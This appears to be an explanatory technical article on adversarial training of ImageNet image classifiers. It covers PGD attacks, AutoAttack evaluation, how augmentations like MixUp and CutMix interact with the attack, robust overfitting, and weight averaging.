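# Data augmentation and long training schedules in ImageNet adversarial training

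## What adversarial training on ImageNet involves

Adversarial training trains an image classifier to resist small, malicious changes to its input. An attacker with access to a classifier can make it name the wrong object by changing a photograph's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. The altered photograph is called an adversarial example. Adversarial training generates these examples throughout training and fits the classifier to them instead of the original photographs. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, still count it among the most effective defences on standard benchmarks.

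Researchers worked out most of the rules of thumb for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny images. ImageNet has far larger images and many more classes, so they had to reconsider how strongly to augment the training images before attacking them and how many passes to make through the dataset.

### The budget and the objective

An attack needs a limit, since an attacker with complete freedom could replace the photograph with another. The usual limit is on the ℓ∞ ("ell-infinity") norm of the change, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. If x is the image and δ the change, the attacker must keep every entry of δ between −ε and +ε, where ε is the perturbation budget. Work on ImageNet mostly uses ε = 4/255. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 116 to 124. The attacker may change every value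 in the image at once, each within this limit.

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, write the training problem in its standard form, given here for the ℓ∞ case:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{(x_i, y_i)} \; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

Here f is the network, θ its weights, y the correct label, and L the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse (normally the cross-entropy). The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change to the image that raises the loss most. The trainer then has to find weights that keep the loss low despite that change, which is the outer minimum. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so in practice a short gradient-based search is used to approximate the solution.

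### One training step

With a single attack step, one round of training on a batch of images goes as follows.

1. Run the images through the network and compute the loss (the forward pass).
2. Hold the weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This gives one number per pixel value: how fast the loss rises as that value rises.
3. Move every pixel value by a fixed amount, up where its gradient is positive and down where it is negative. Only the sign of the gradient counts.
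4. Pull back any value that has gone outside the budget or the valid pixel range. This is the projection.
5. Run the altered images through the network, compute the gradient with respect to the weights, and update the weights.

The altered images then go in the bin. When the same photograph comes round again the weights have changed, and the attack starts afresh.

Step 3 uses the sign of the gradient because the budget limits each pixel value separately, to a change of at most ε. A small change δ to the image changes the loss by roughly the sum of g·δ over all pixel values, where g is the gradient. This sum is largest when every value moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient, which raises the loss by about ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. An ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution has 150,528 pixel values, and that many tiny contributions can add up to a wrong answer.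 A single step of size ε is called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced.

The straight-line approximation behind FGSM gets worse as the image moves away from its starting point. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, therefore repeats steps 1 to 4 several times and computes a new gradient each time. In the notation of Huang and colleagues, the update is

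$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x^{(t)}), y)\big)\Big)$$

where α is the step size and Π the projection. Take a pixel value of 120, a budget of 4 and a step size of 2. If the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 122, then to 124, then to 126, and the projection returns it to 124. If the sign turns at the third step, it goes back to 122.

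The number of attack steps used in training depends partly on budget. One step takes the least compute but can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network stays accurate against one-step attacks while its robustness to multi-step attacks collapses. Researchers are still looking for ways to prevent this, as in *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026). Using more steps mostly avoids the problem, but the gains from adding steps shrink quickly. Wang, Li and colleagues, in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, varied the number of steps in the final stage of training a mid-sized vision transformer. Accuracy under a 20-step attack was 50.6% with one training step, 52.3% with two and 52.5% with three. Going from one step to three also lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 75.0% to 73.0% and doubled the compute. ImageNet work has settled on two or three steps. Singh and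 colleagues use two steps of APGD, a version of PGD with an automatic step size, and the four main classifiers in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained with three-step PGD.

### Measuring the result

A trained network's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that it classifies correctly. Its robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after an attack on each image. Robust accuracy depends on the attack, because a strong attack makes the network misclassify many images that it would classify correctly under a weak one.

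To make results comparable, most papers report robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. The first is APGD on the cross-entropy loss. The second is APGD aimed at particular wrong classes, with a loss based on differences between the network's class scores. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the prediction. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs and no gradients, so it can break defences that work only by making gradients unhelpful to an attacker. An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly after all four attacks.

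On ImageNet the usual test set is 5,000 validation images chosen by RobustBench, the public leaderboard of robust models. At an accuracy near 50%, sampling alone gives a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points on 5,000 images and 1.6 on 1,000, so small differences between papers are unreliable. Comparisons between two networks tested on the same images are somewhat more precise, because a hard image tends to be hard for both. AutoAttack is also slow. In *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) needed 5.4 hours on one H100, a data-centre GPU, to run it on 1,000 images for a single large network. Many comparisons of training recipes therefore use a faster attack. Singh and colleagues use only the targeted APGD attack for some of theirs, and estimate its error at one to two points relative to the full AutoAttack.

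In late 2026, the best ImageNet robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 is near 60% on the RobustBench leaderboard and 71.0% or more for networks trained on web-scale data. The top leaderboard model is a Swin-L network with an extra step that makes its internal features sparser. Wang, Luo and colleagues list it at 58.92%, but Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, took 62.12% from RobustBench for the same model. The most likely explanation for the difference is a later, stronger attack, since RobustBench sometimes lists a figure from an evaluation that goes beyond AutoAttack. Wang, Li and colleagues reached 71.0% by training a network of a billion parameters on more than a billion images from the web.

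Making a model robust lowers its clean accuracy. Across the 30 ImageNet models on the leaderboard, Bunzel found that clean accuracy was on average 8.5 points below that of the same architecture after ordinary training. Some recipes raise robust accuracy by giving up more clean accuracy, while others raise both, so comparing recipes requires both numbers.

### Why ImageNet differs from CIFAR-10

Nearly all work on ImageNet adversarial training uses ImageNet-1k, the 1,000-class version of the dataset. Almost all the settings differ from those used for CIFAR-10.

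| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-1k |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | 50,000 | about 1.28 million |
| Classes | 10 | 1,000 |
| Training images per class | 5,000 | about 1,280 |
| Usual input size in pixels | 32 × 32 | 224 × 224 |
| Pixel values per image | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Usual ε | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| Common number of attack steps in training | 10 | 1 to 3 |

Adversarial training is no easier on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, despite the smaller ε. The attacker can change 49 times as many pixel values in an ImageNet image, and for a fixed ε, higher resolution makes the attack stronger. The network must also separate 1,000 classes, some of them as similar as dog breeds, with about a quarter as many examples per class. A network that can memorise the CIFAR-10 training set under attack may be unable to fit ImageNet under attack at all, in which case a remedy for memorisation would have no effect or do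 harm.

The other difference is compute. One epoch, or trip through the dataset, covers about 1,250 times as many pixel values on ImageNet-1k as on CIFAR-10. Adversarial training multiplies the compute, because each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass before the one that updates the weights. A rough measure is the number of passes per image, which is the number of epochs times one more than the number of attack steps. Over 300 epochs, ordinary training makes 300 passes per image, while training with three attack steps makes 1,200, or about 1.5 billion across the dataset. Wang, Li and colleagues cite a range of 3 to 30 times the compute of ordinary training, depending on the attack.

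Few groups have the computing budget for many such runs, so full-scale comparisons that change one part of the training set-up at a time are scarce, and set-ups are often chosen based on smaller-scale experiments. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022) compared thirty-two training set-ups on a subset of 100 ImageNet classes, because they estimated that using the full dataset would take more than 100 days on a TPUv3, one of Google's AI chips. Singh and colleagues left two families of networks out of their study because they lacked the computing budget.

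### The networks

The same few image classifiers appear often in this literature. The letter after a classifier's name gives its size, usually T (tiny), S (small), B (base) or L (large). ConvNeXt ranges from about 29 million parameters (T) to 198 million (L).

- ResNet-50 is the standard convolutional network of 50 layers. It slides small filters over the image, and shortcut connections carry each block's input past the block.
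- ViT, the vision transformer, cuts the image into patches, typically of 16 × 16 pixels, and relates every patch to every other through a mechanism called attention.
- DeiT is a ViT with a training recipe that makes it work on ImageNet-1k alone, without a much larger dataset to start from.
- XCiT is a transformer that computes attention between feature channels instead of between patches.
- Swin is a transformer that confines attention to small windows, shifts the windows from layer to layer, and reduces the resolution in stages.
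- ConvNeXt is a ResNet rebuilt with ideas from Swin. It has no attention, only convolutions.
- ConvStem is a replacement for one part of a network. ViT and ConvNeXt normally cut the image into patches in a single layer; a ConvStem does the same job gradually, with four small convolutional layers in a ViT and two in a ConvNeXt.

### The ordinary recipe, and the question

Ordinary training of these newer networks follows a recipe that goes back to DeiT. The recipe heavily distorts images before the network receives them. RandAugment applies randomly chosen operations such as rotations and colour shifts, MixUp blends two images, CutMix pastes a piece of one image into another, and Random Erasing wipes out a rectangle. Label smoothing takes a little of the target probability, typically 0.1, from the correct class and spreads it across all classes to reduce overconfidence. Training lasts about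 300 epochs. XCiT and other later transformers use the recipe with few changes, as does ConvNeXt.

The need for heavy augmentation is usually explained by transformers' lack of built-in knowledge about images. A convolution applies the same small filter across the whole image, which builds in the ideas that nearby pixels are related and that an object is the same wherever it appears. A transformer has to learn most of this from examples. Heavy augmentation supplies more varied examples than the dataset contains, and a long schedule gives the network time to train on them. Debenedetti and colleagues quote a clean accuracy (accuracy without any attack) of 82.0% for XCiT-S, against 76.0% for a widely used ResNet-50. That ResNet-50 was trained without heavy augmentation, which also helps ResNets, so the architecture doesn't account for all of the six-point difference.

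There are arguments for and against using the same recipe when every training image is also attacked. Adversarial training leaves a large gap between performance on training images and on test images, and late in training it is prone to robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test images while still rising on training images. More varied data should help with both problems. But the attack already makes each image harder to learn, and Debenedetti and colleagues suspect that this alone restrains the network so much that heavy augmentation only makes training harder. Whether the recipe helps should therefore depend on whether a given network, at a given length of training, is closer to memorising its attacked images or to failing to fit them.

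## How image augmentation and soft labels enter an adversarial training step

Before the attack, the training program crops and distorts a photograph and may blend it with another. The attack then starts from this augmented image as it would from an ordinary photograph. Some augmentations also change the label, so the network has to learn a target such as 70% dog and 30% cat. A target like this, which spreads its probability over several classes, is called a soft label, as opposed to a hard label, which puts all the probability on one class.

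Singh and colleagues combine four image operations with label smoothing on ImageNet. Their settings are close to ConvNeXt's ordinary recipe, but they leave out stochastic depth, which skips random layers during training.

| Component | Effect on the image | Effect on the label | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | distorts shapes or colours | none | two operations, magnitude 9, probability 0.5 |
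| Random Erasing | overwrites a rectangle | none | probability 0.25 |
| MixUp | blends in a second image | blends the two labels | strength 0.8 |
| CutMix | pastes in part of a second image | weights the two labels by area | none listed (1 in ConvNeXt's recipe) |
| Label smoothing | none | moves some probability to all classes | 0.1 |

### Operations that leave the label alone

Cropping comes first, and even a "light" recipe can crop severely. In the ImageNet runs of Debenedetti and colleagues, the random crop covers 8% to 100% of the photograph and is then resized to the full input size. When they fine-tuned their networks on the tiny CIFAR images, they raised the lower limit to 80% and dropped colour jitter, because they reasoned that too few of the original pixels would otherwise remain and the network would underfit.

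RandAugment then picks operations uniformly at random from a fixed list, which includes rotations, shears, shifts, and changes of brightness, contrast and colour. Earlier automatic methods needed a separate search for the best combination of operations. RandAugment mostly replaces this search with two numbers, the number of operations to pick and a single magnitude that sets how strong they all are. In timm, the image-model library that much of this work builds on, a rotation at magnitude 9 turns the image by 27 degrees.

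The third number in the table, 0.5, is ambiguous. Singh and colleagues call it a "random probability", which may mean that each picked operation has an even chance of taking effect. A quarter of the images would then undergo neither operation, half would undergo one and a quarter would undergo both. But the number may instead describe how much the magnitude varies. In the configuration strings that MindSpore Lab documents for a similar library, "mstd0.5" sets the standard deviation of random noise in the magnitude to 0.5. In that case, most magnitudes would fall between 8 and 10, and the setting would not determine how often an operation takes effect. Anyone reproducing the recipe should check which definition their software uses.

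Random Erasing fills a rectangle in the image either with zeros or with random values that have the same mean and standard deviation as the dataset. Hugging Face's *Data*, the documentation of timm's data loading, lists the fill type and the number of rectangles as separate options, so two recipes that both apply Random Erasing to each image with probability 0.25 may still erase differently. An image labeled "dog" keeps that label even if the rectangle covers most of the dog.

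### Operations that change the label

To blend labels, the program first writes each one as a list of 1,000 numbers, with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other. MixUp takes two images x₁ and x₂ with labels y₁ and y₂ in this form and computes

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)\,x_2, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda)\,y_2, \qquad \lambda \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha, \alpha)$$

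The program draws the weight λ, a number between 0 and 1, at random from a Beta distribution. The strength α sets the distribution's shape. At α = 1, every λ is equally likely. A smaller α makes values near 0 and 1 more likely, so one image tends to dominate, while a larger α makes even blends more likely. With α set to 0.8, one image gets at least 90% of the weight in about a quarter of draws, and the heavier image gets 77% on average.

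CutMix combines two images without blending their pixels:

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_1 + (1 - M) \odot x_2$$

Here M is a mask that is 0 inside a rectangle and 1 everywhere else, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The result shows the second image inside the rectangle and the first image elsewhere. The rectangle's height and width are √(1−λ) times those of the image, so it covers a fraction 1−λ of the image. The label formula is the same as for MixUp. With λ = 0.7 and a 224 × 224 image, the rectangle is about 123 pixels on each side and the second label gets a weight of 0.3. If the rectangle extends past the border, the usual code crops it and recomputes λ from the area left inside the image.

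Recipes that list both MixUp and CutMix normally apply at most one of them to each image. By default, timm picks one of the two at random for each batch, with equal probability, and pairs images within the batch.

Label smoothing changes only the target. With smoothing s and K classes, the final target is

$$q = (1-s)\,\tilde{y} + \frac{s}{K}$$

Each class gets a label weight of at least s/K, and the classes in the picture share the remaining 1−s. Smoothing the labels before mixing them gives the same result as smoothing them afterward, because both operations are weighted averages.

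### A worked example

Suppose MixUp draws λ = 0.7 for a photograph of a dog and one of a cat, and the recipe uses label smoothing of 0.1 over 1,000 classes. Smoothing multiplies the mixed labels by 0.9 and adds 0.1/1,000 = 0.0001 to every class, so the targets are 0.6301 for dog, 0.2701 for cat and 0.0001 for each of the other 998 classes.

- Dog: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.0001 = 0.6301
- Cat: 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.0001 = 0.2701
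- Each of the other 998 classes: 0.0001

These add up to 1. If a pixel has the value 200 in the dog photograph and 100 in the cat photograph, its blended value is 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 100 = 170. At ε = 4/255, the attack may change this to any value from 166 to 174. MixUp has already changed the dog photograph's value by 30, but that doesn't count toward ε, which limits only the attack.

Under CutMix, the same pixel would be 200 if it fell outside the rectangle and 100 if it fell inside. The attack could then move it within 196 to 204 in the first case, or within 96 to 104 in the second.

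The network's loss on a soft label is the cross-entropy

$$\mathcal{L}(p, q) = -\sum_{k} q_k \log p_k$$

where p holds the network's probabilities. With a hard label, the loss can fall to zero. With a soft label it cannot, because even a network that reproduces the target exactly has a loss equal to the target's entropy. In the example this minimum is about 1.56, and for a single photograph with smoothing of 0.1 it is about 1.01. A high training loss under heavy augmentation is therefore not by itself a sign of underfitting, and loss curves from recipes with different labels are not directly comparable.

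### The order of operations

A complete adversarial training step with heavy augmentation goes like this:

1. Crop and flip the images, and apply RandAugment and Random Erasing.
2. Combine pairs of images with MixUp or CutMix, and build the soft label, including the smoothing.
3. Attack the combined image, using the soft label to compute the loss and staying within ε of the combined image.
4. Compute the loss of the attacked image against the same soft label, and update the weights.

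Random Erasing may also come after the mixing, depending on the software. The program draws new random augmentations each time it uses an image, but keeps them fixed throughout the attack steps.

Attacking first and augmenting afterwards would weaken the attack. If the attacker raised a pixel in the dog image by 4 and MixUp then gave that image a weight of 0.7, the mixed pixel would rise by only 2.8. Random Erasing would delete part of the perturbation, and a rotation would move it and blur it slightly. The attacker would also have optimised the perturbation for an image the network never trains on.

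Released code supports the view that augmentation comes before the attack. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) benchmarked 55 ImageNet models and introduced the software platform ARES. The platform's tutorial, *Robust Training for Image Classification*, by Tsinghua University's machine-learning group THU-ML, allows heavy augmentation in adversarial training and puts the augmentation settings in the training configuration. In THU-ML's *Source code for ares.utils.adv*, the attack function takes a finished batch of images with their targets and does no augmentation of its own. It first undoes the normalisation, a rescaling of pixel values at or near the end of image preparation. It then stores the images as the centre of the ε limit, runs the attack steps and returns the altered batch. One of the three options for the attack's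 loss is named "mixup" and takes soft targets, which would make little sense unless the images were mixed before the attack.

Image augmentation and soft labels add no forward or backward passes through the network. Mixing a batch of images produces a batch of the same size, so 50 epochs with two attack steps take 150 passes per image with or without heavy augmentation. Training takes more compute only if it needs more epochs.

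### Where implementations differ

The most consequential choice is which label the attack uses. ARES has separate loss settings for the attack and the weight update. THU-ML's *ares.utils package* documents that the attack uses plain cross-entropy by default, while another function builds the training loss according to the MixUp setting. In recent versions of PyTorch, plain cross-entropy accepts either a class number or a full list of probabilities, so the default can still attack a soft label if the training program passes one in. Singh and colleagues also use cross-entropy for the attack. A paper that reports only "cross-entropy" therefore doesn't show whether the attack used a soft label or a hard one.

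Implementations also differ in which altered image they keep. Plain PGD returns the image from the last step, while ARES by default returns the one from the step with the highest loss. With plain cross-entropy, ARES chooses this step for each image separately, but timm's soft-target loss returns only the batch average, so ARES must keep or replace the whole batch together. Training then uses a weaker version of any image whose own loss peaked at a different step.

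The network's mode during the attack matters for architectures that use batch normalisation, such as ResNet-50 and XCiT. Batch normalisation rescales its inputs using the current batch's statistics in training mode and stored averages in evaluation mode. ARES switches the network to evaluation mode to build the adversarial examples, then back to training mode. Debenedetti and colleagues left theirs in training mode because of a bug in the software for Google's TPU chips. They expected no effect on overall robustness, citing *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2021), which tested this setting. Standard ViT and ConvNeXt networks use layer normalisation instead, which works the same way in both modes.

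### How soft labels redirect the attack

A network computes a score for each class and turns the scores into probabilities. The derivative of the cross-entropy with respect to the score of class k is p_k − q_k, where p_k is the network's probability for that class and q_k is the target probability. To raise the loss, the attack searches for pixel changes that raise the scores of classes where this difference is positive and lower the scores of classes where it is negative.

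The table applies this to the blend of dog and cat, for two possible states of the network. The hard label is "dog", and the soft label comes from the worked example.

| | Dog | Cat | All other classes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure network: probabilities | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Derivatives with the hard label | −0.50 | +0.20 | +0.30 |
| Derivatives with the soft label | −0.13 | −0.07 | +0.20 |
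| Confident network: probabilities | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Derivatives with the soft label | +0.17 | −0.12 | −0.05 |

With the hard label, the attack can raise the loss by increasing the network's score for the cat. Since the image does contain a cat, and the weight update trains towards a target that includes it, part of the attack's perturbation budget goes into a change that is hardly an error. With the soft label, if the network is unsure, the attack lowers the scores for both animals and raises those for absent classes, which is closer to what an attacker wants at test time.

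The confident network gives the dog more probability than the soft label does, so the attack's first step raises the loss by increasing the dog's probability further, and the top prediction stays correct. Label smoothing can have the same effect without any mixing, once the network's probability for the correct class exceeds 0.9001. This is a drawback of soft labels because a test-time attacker would lower the correct class's probability, so training on such examples probably does less for robustness. How often this happens depends on the network's confidence. It should be less common on ImageNet under attack, where even strong networks misclassify a large share of images, than on an easier dataset.

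### How the image operations change the attacker's power

The budget stays at ε whatever the augmentation does to the picture, but the same ε can matter more or less. MixUp reduces the contrast of both photographs. Rewriting the attacked blend makes this explicit:

$$\tilde{x} + \delta = \lambda\left(x_1 + \frac{\delta}{\lambda}\right) + (1-\lambda)\,x_2$$

A change of 4 is as large relative to the faded dog as a change of 4/0.7 ≈ 5.7 is in the original photograph. For the cat, the equivalent change is 4/0.3 ≈ 13.3. The network has to recognise both animals from weaker signals while the attacker's changes stay at full size. CutMix avoids this because the visible part of each animal keeps its original contrast.

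RandAugment can help or hinder the attacker, depending on the operation. Halving the contrast doubles the relative size of the perturbation, and raising the contrast reduces it. If an operation brightens a pixel to 255, the attacker can only lower it, to no less than 251. Shifts and rotations leave empty areas at the border that the attacker can still alter. Similarly, Random Erasing removes evidence about the object, but the attacker can still change as many pixel values as before.

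### Keeping or disturbing local detail

Each operation also makes classification harder before any attack. With RandAugment, the network must recognise objects at odd angles and in odd colours, and with Random Erasing, from incomplete views. With MixUp and CutMix, it must identify two objects and estimate each one's share of the image. Singh and colleagues argue that heavy augmentation makes the learning problem more complex and so requires longer training.

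The operations affect small neighbourhoods of pixels differently, which matters because the first layers of these networks respond to edges and textures a few pixels across. CutMix leaves nearly all of these neighbourhoods intact. In the earlier example, the border of the 123-pixel rectangle typically crosses about 30 of a ViT's 196 patches, and each of the other 85% or so comes whole from one photograph. Random Erasing also leaves patches outside its rectangle intact. MixUp alters every patch, often by laying the texture of one object over the outline of another.

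RandAugment's operations differ in how they affect local detail. A shift moves the detail without changing it, a rotation changes the direction of every edge and resamples the pixels, and an operation such as posterising, which reduces the number of colour levels, destroys fine gradations.

This distinction could matter more in adversarial training than in ordinary training. A perturbation of at most 4/255 mostly disturbs faint, fine detail, so a robust network has to rely on patterns strong enough to survive it. MixUp and the harsher RandAugment operations weaken or distort those stronger patterns, which adds to the difficulty the attack already creates. CutMix mainly changes which objects appear next to each other and how much of each is visible. By this reasoning, CutMix should combine better with an attack than MixUp, even though both use the same kind of label.

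## Robust overfitting, and why augmentation seemed useless on CIFAR-10

An ordinary image classifier's accuracy on test images usually keeps improving or levels off even after the network has memorised its training set. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) showed that adversarial training, by contrast, makes the network much less robust on test images if it continues past a certain point. They also found that Cutout and MixUp, two common augmentations against overfitting, did no better than stopping early. Two other groups reached similar conclusions about augmentation at around the same time.

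### The learning curve

Their main example is a Wide ResNet, a ResNet with more channels in each layer, trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 for 200 epochs. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, starts at 0.1 and falls tenfold at epoch 100 and again at epoch 150. Shortly after the first drop, robust accuracy under 10-step PGD jumps to 56.8%. It then falls to 48.6% by the end of training, while the loss on attacked training images keeps decreasing. Clean accuracy rises slightly over the same period, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so tracking it alone would not reveal the problem.

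A likely reason for the timing is that large updates keep disturbing the weights, so the network can retain only patterns that many images share. Smaller updates let it fit finer detail, which helps at first, but more and more of that detail is peculiar to single training images. Rice and colleagues tried smoother learning-rate schedules, which gave smoother curves but still led to overfitting. The best checkpoints (saved copies of the network) from these schedules were worse than the best one from the schedule with a sudden drop. Larger networks reached higher peak robustness but also lost robustness afterwards.

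A short schedule can avoid the decline. With a one-step attack and a 50-epoch schedule that raises the learning rate and then lowers it to zero, the network finished at 46.8%, about the same as the best checkpoint of a 200-epoch run (46.3%). Training for too many epochs brought the overfitting back.

### Early stopping against augmentation

Early stopping means saving checkpoints during training and keeping the one with the highest robust accuracy on held-out images. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images. The ResNet-18 checkpoint they chose reached 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the best checkpoint of the run.

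Early stopping also accounted for much of the progress that newer training methods had reported. TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, adds a penalty when an attack changes the network's predictions. Its published accuracy was 56.6% under a 20-step attack. Plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 57.7% with the same architecture and attack settings.

The table shows robust accuracy under PGD for the same ResNet-18 with several remedies for overfitting, each at its best strength. Cutout blanks out a square of the image, much like Random Erasing. For early stopping, the "end of training" figure is the robust accuracy of the chosen checkpoint.

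| Remedy | End of training | Best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping alone | 53.1% | 53.3% |
| Weight decay (penalty on large weights) | 44.8% | 53.6% |
| Cutout | 51.2% | 53.3% |
| MixUp | 50.9% | 53.7% |
| 500,000 extra images with machine-made labels | 52.9% | 59.8% |

At the end of training, Cutout and MixUp were about two points behind early stopping. Combining them with early stopping gained at most 0.4 points, which is within sampling error on 10,000 test images. Weak settings failed to prevent overfitting, and strong ones regularized the network too much. Only the extra images clearly helped, by about six points when combined with early stopping. More varied data can evidently help the network, but Cutout and MixUp didn't provide the right kind of variety.

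The negative results concern augmentation beyond cropping and flipping, which every run already used. Those two augmentations matter a great deal. When Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021) removed them from the same kind of training in *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, robust accuracy rose only during the first 5% of the run.

### Does ImageNet overfit at all?

Rice and colleagues also reported robust overfitting on ImageNet, where they continued training two robust ResNet-50 networks that another group had released. The network for ε = 4/255 started at 33.6% robust accuracy under PGD and rose to 37.3% at its best checkpoint. Over the last five epochs it averaged 14.5%, which is 22.8 points below its peak, compared with a drop of 8.2 points on CIFAR-10. The other network, trained against ℓ2 attacks, which limit the overall size of the change instead of the change to each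 pixel value, fell from 37.0% to 5.2%.

These declines may not be the same phenomenon as on CIFAR-10. The final robust accuracy of the ε = 4/255 network had a standard deviation of 8.9 points across the last five epochs, against 0.4 on CIFAR-10. Its clean accuracy also fell, from 63.0% to 49.5%, with a standard deviation of 14.3 points, whereas memorisation on CIFAR-10 left clean accuracy intact. The ImageNet network's wide swings between epochs may reflect unstable training as well as overfitting.

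The length of training is also uncertain, because Rice and colleagues could not find the training logs for the ε = 4/255 network. The ℓ2 network had already trained for at least 110 epochs, and its accuracy didn't change significantly until they cut the learning rate again at epoch 150. The runs show that robust accuracy on ImageNet can collapse if training continues long enough at a low learning rate, but not that a 50- or 100-epoch run from scratch would overfit. The early gain of 3.7 points suggests that the ε = 4/255 network had been stopped too soon.

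### Weight averaging changes the result

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, reversed the verdict on augmentation by combining it with weight averaging. After every update, the training program also updates a running average of the weights:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta$$

Here θ is the current weights, θ′ their average, and τ a decay rate just below 1. The program continues to train θ and uses θ′ only for testing. With τ = 0.999, the average mostly reflects the last 1,000 updates, about ten epochs at the batch size used. Averaging needs memory for a second copy of the weights but no extra forward or backward passes during training.

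They trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs using TRADES with ten attack steps, and cut the learning rate tenfold two-thirds of the way through. As expected, augmenting images before the attack worked significantly better than augmenting them afterwards. For testing, they added another strong attack to AutoAttack's two main gradient attacks, and the results closely matched those of the full AutoAttack.

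For WRN-28-10, a Wide ResNet with 36 million parameters, crop-only augmentation gave 53.7% robust accuracy without averaging and 54.4% with it. CutMix gave 57.5% with averaging, and the reported figures imply about 52.5% without it, which is worse than cropping alone and consistent with the earlier negative results. Averaging therefore added less than one point with crop-only augmentation and about five with CutMix.

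CutMix also helped across network sizes. All the networks in this table use weight averaging.

| Network | Robust accuracy, crop-only | Robust accuracy, CutMix | Clean accuracy, crop-only | Clean accuracy, CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 50.5% | 52.3% | 83.1% | 80.6% |
| ResNet-34 | 52.5% | 54.8% | 84.7% | 83.4% |
| WRN-28-10 | 54.4% | 57.5% | 84.3% | 86.1% |
| WRN-70-16 | 57.2% | 60.1% | 86.0% | 87.3% |

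The largest network, with 267 million parameters, reached 60.07% robust accuracy, 2.93 points above the previous best for training without external data. The two small ResNets gained robustness but lost clean accuracy, while the Wide ResNets improved on both. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with small images, CutMix raised the robust accuracy of WRN-28-10 from 21.8% to 23.8%.

### Why averaging needs augmentation

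Rebuffi and colleagues explain the result by comparing weight averaging to an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are averaged. An ensemble improves on its members if they are about equally accurate but make different mistakes. If the network's output is close to linear in its weights over the range that the snapshots cover, averaging the weights has nearly the same effect as averaging the predictions:

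$$f_{\bar\theta}(x) \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_{\theta_i}(x)$$

They assume this linearity, citing earlier observations that adversarially trained networks tend to be locally linear.

With crop-only augmentation, robust overfitting makes each later snapshot worse, so the average includes more and more weak snapshots. With CutMix, robust accuracy stays level after the learning-rate drop, so the snapshots are equally good. They could still be near copies of one another, in which case averaging them would gain nothing.

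To check this, Rebuffi and colleagues took three snapshots from one CutMix run and compared them on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. All three had about the same robust accuracy, but on average each one failed on 888 images that the other two classified correctly under attack. A majority vote would correct all of these errors, though it would also lose any image that only one snapshot got right. An attacker who targets the combined network can also undo some of the gain, so the count of 888 is evidence that the snapshots differ but doesn't measure how much averaging helps.

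They also varied the decay rate τ. With CutMix, a longer average always gave higher robust accuracy. With crop-only augmentation, the best τ was 0.9925, an average over about 133 updates, or less than an epoch and a half. With longer averages, the harm from including overfitted snapshots outweighed the benefit of combining different ones.

Real ensembles gave similar results. An ensemble of two independently trained CutMix networks reached 56.35%, 3.8 points above a single one, while two crop-only networks reached 55.69%, a reported gain of 1.25 points. The crop-only gain is probably understated, because its single-network baseline of 54.44% equals the figure the paper reports elsewhere with weight averaging. The gain over the unaveraged 53.66% would be about two points, still well below the gain with CutMix.

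### Why MixUp does worse than CutMix

MixUp also prevented robust accuracy from falling late in training. But with weight averaging, it beat crop-only augmentation by only about one point, while CutMix beat it by three. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute MixUp's smaller gain to underfitting. Without averaging, low values of MixUp's strength α led to overfitting, while high values kept robust accuracy low throughout training. With averaging, the best value was 0.2, at which one image gets at least 90% of the weight in about two-thirds of the blends, so most training images are nearly unmixed. Rice and colleagues had settled on α = 1.4, which makes near-even blends common.

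CutMix and Cutout worked best with large changes, using a window 20 pixels wide in a 32-pixel image, or up to 39% of the area. The amount of change therefore can't explain the difference between these methods and MixUp. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from low-level features such as edges and textures, which CutMix preserves better than MixUp.

For further evidence, they trained with one RandAugment operation at a time. Inverting the colours scored 5 to 7 points below the median operation. Posterising scored 4.2 points lower at the higher of two magnitudes, and solarising, which inverts only the bright pixels, scored 2.2 lower at the lower one. Most other differences were below one point, too small to interpret on a validation set of 1,024 images. Dropping these three operations raised RandAugment's robust accuracy with averaging from 55.5% to 56.5%, and adding CutMix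 raised it to 58.1%. This fits the idea about low-level features, although inverted colours may also hurt because they are rare in test images.

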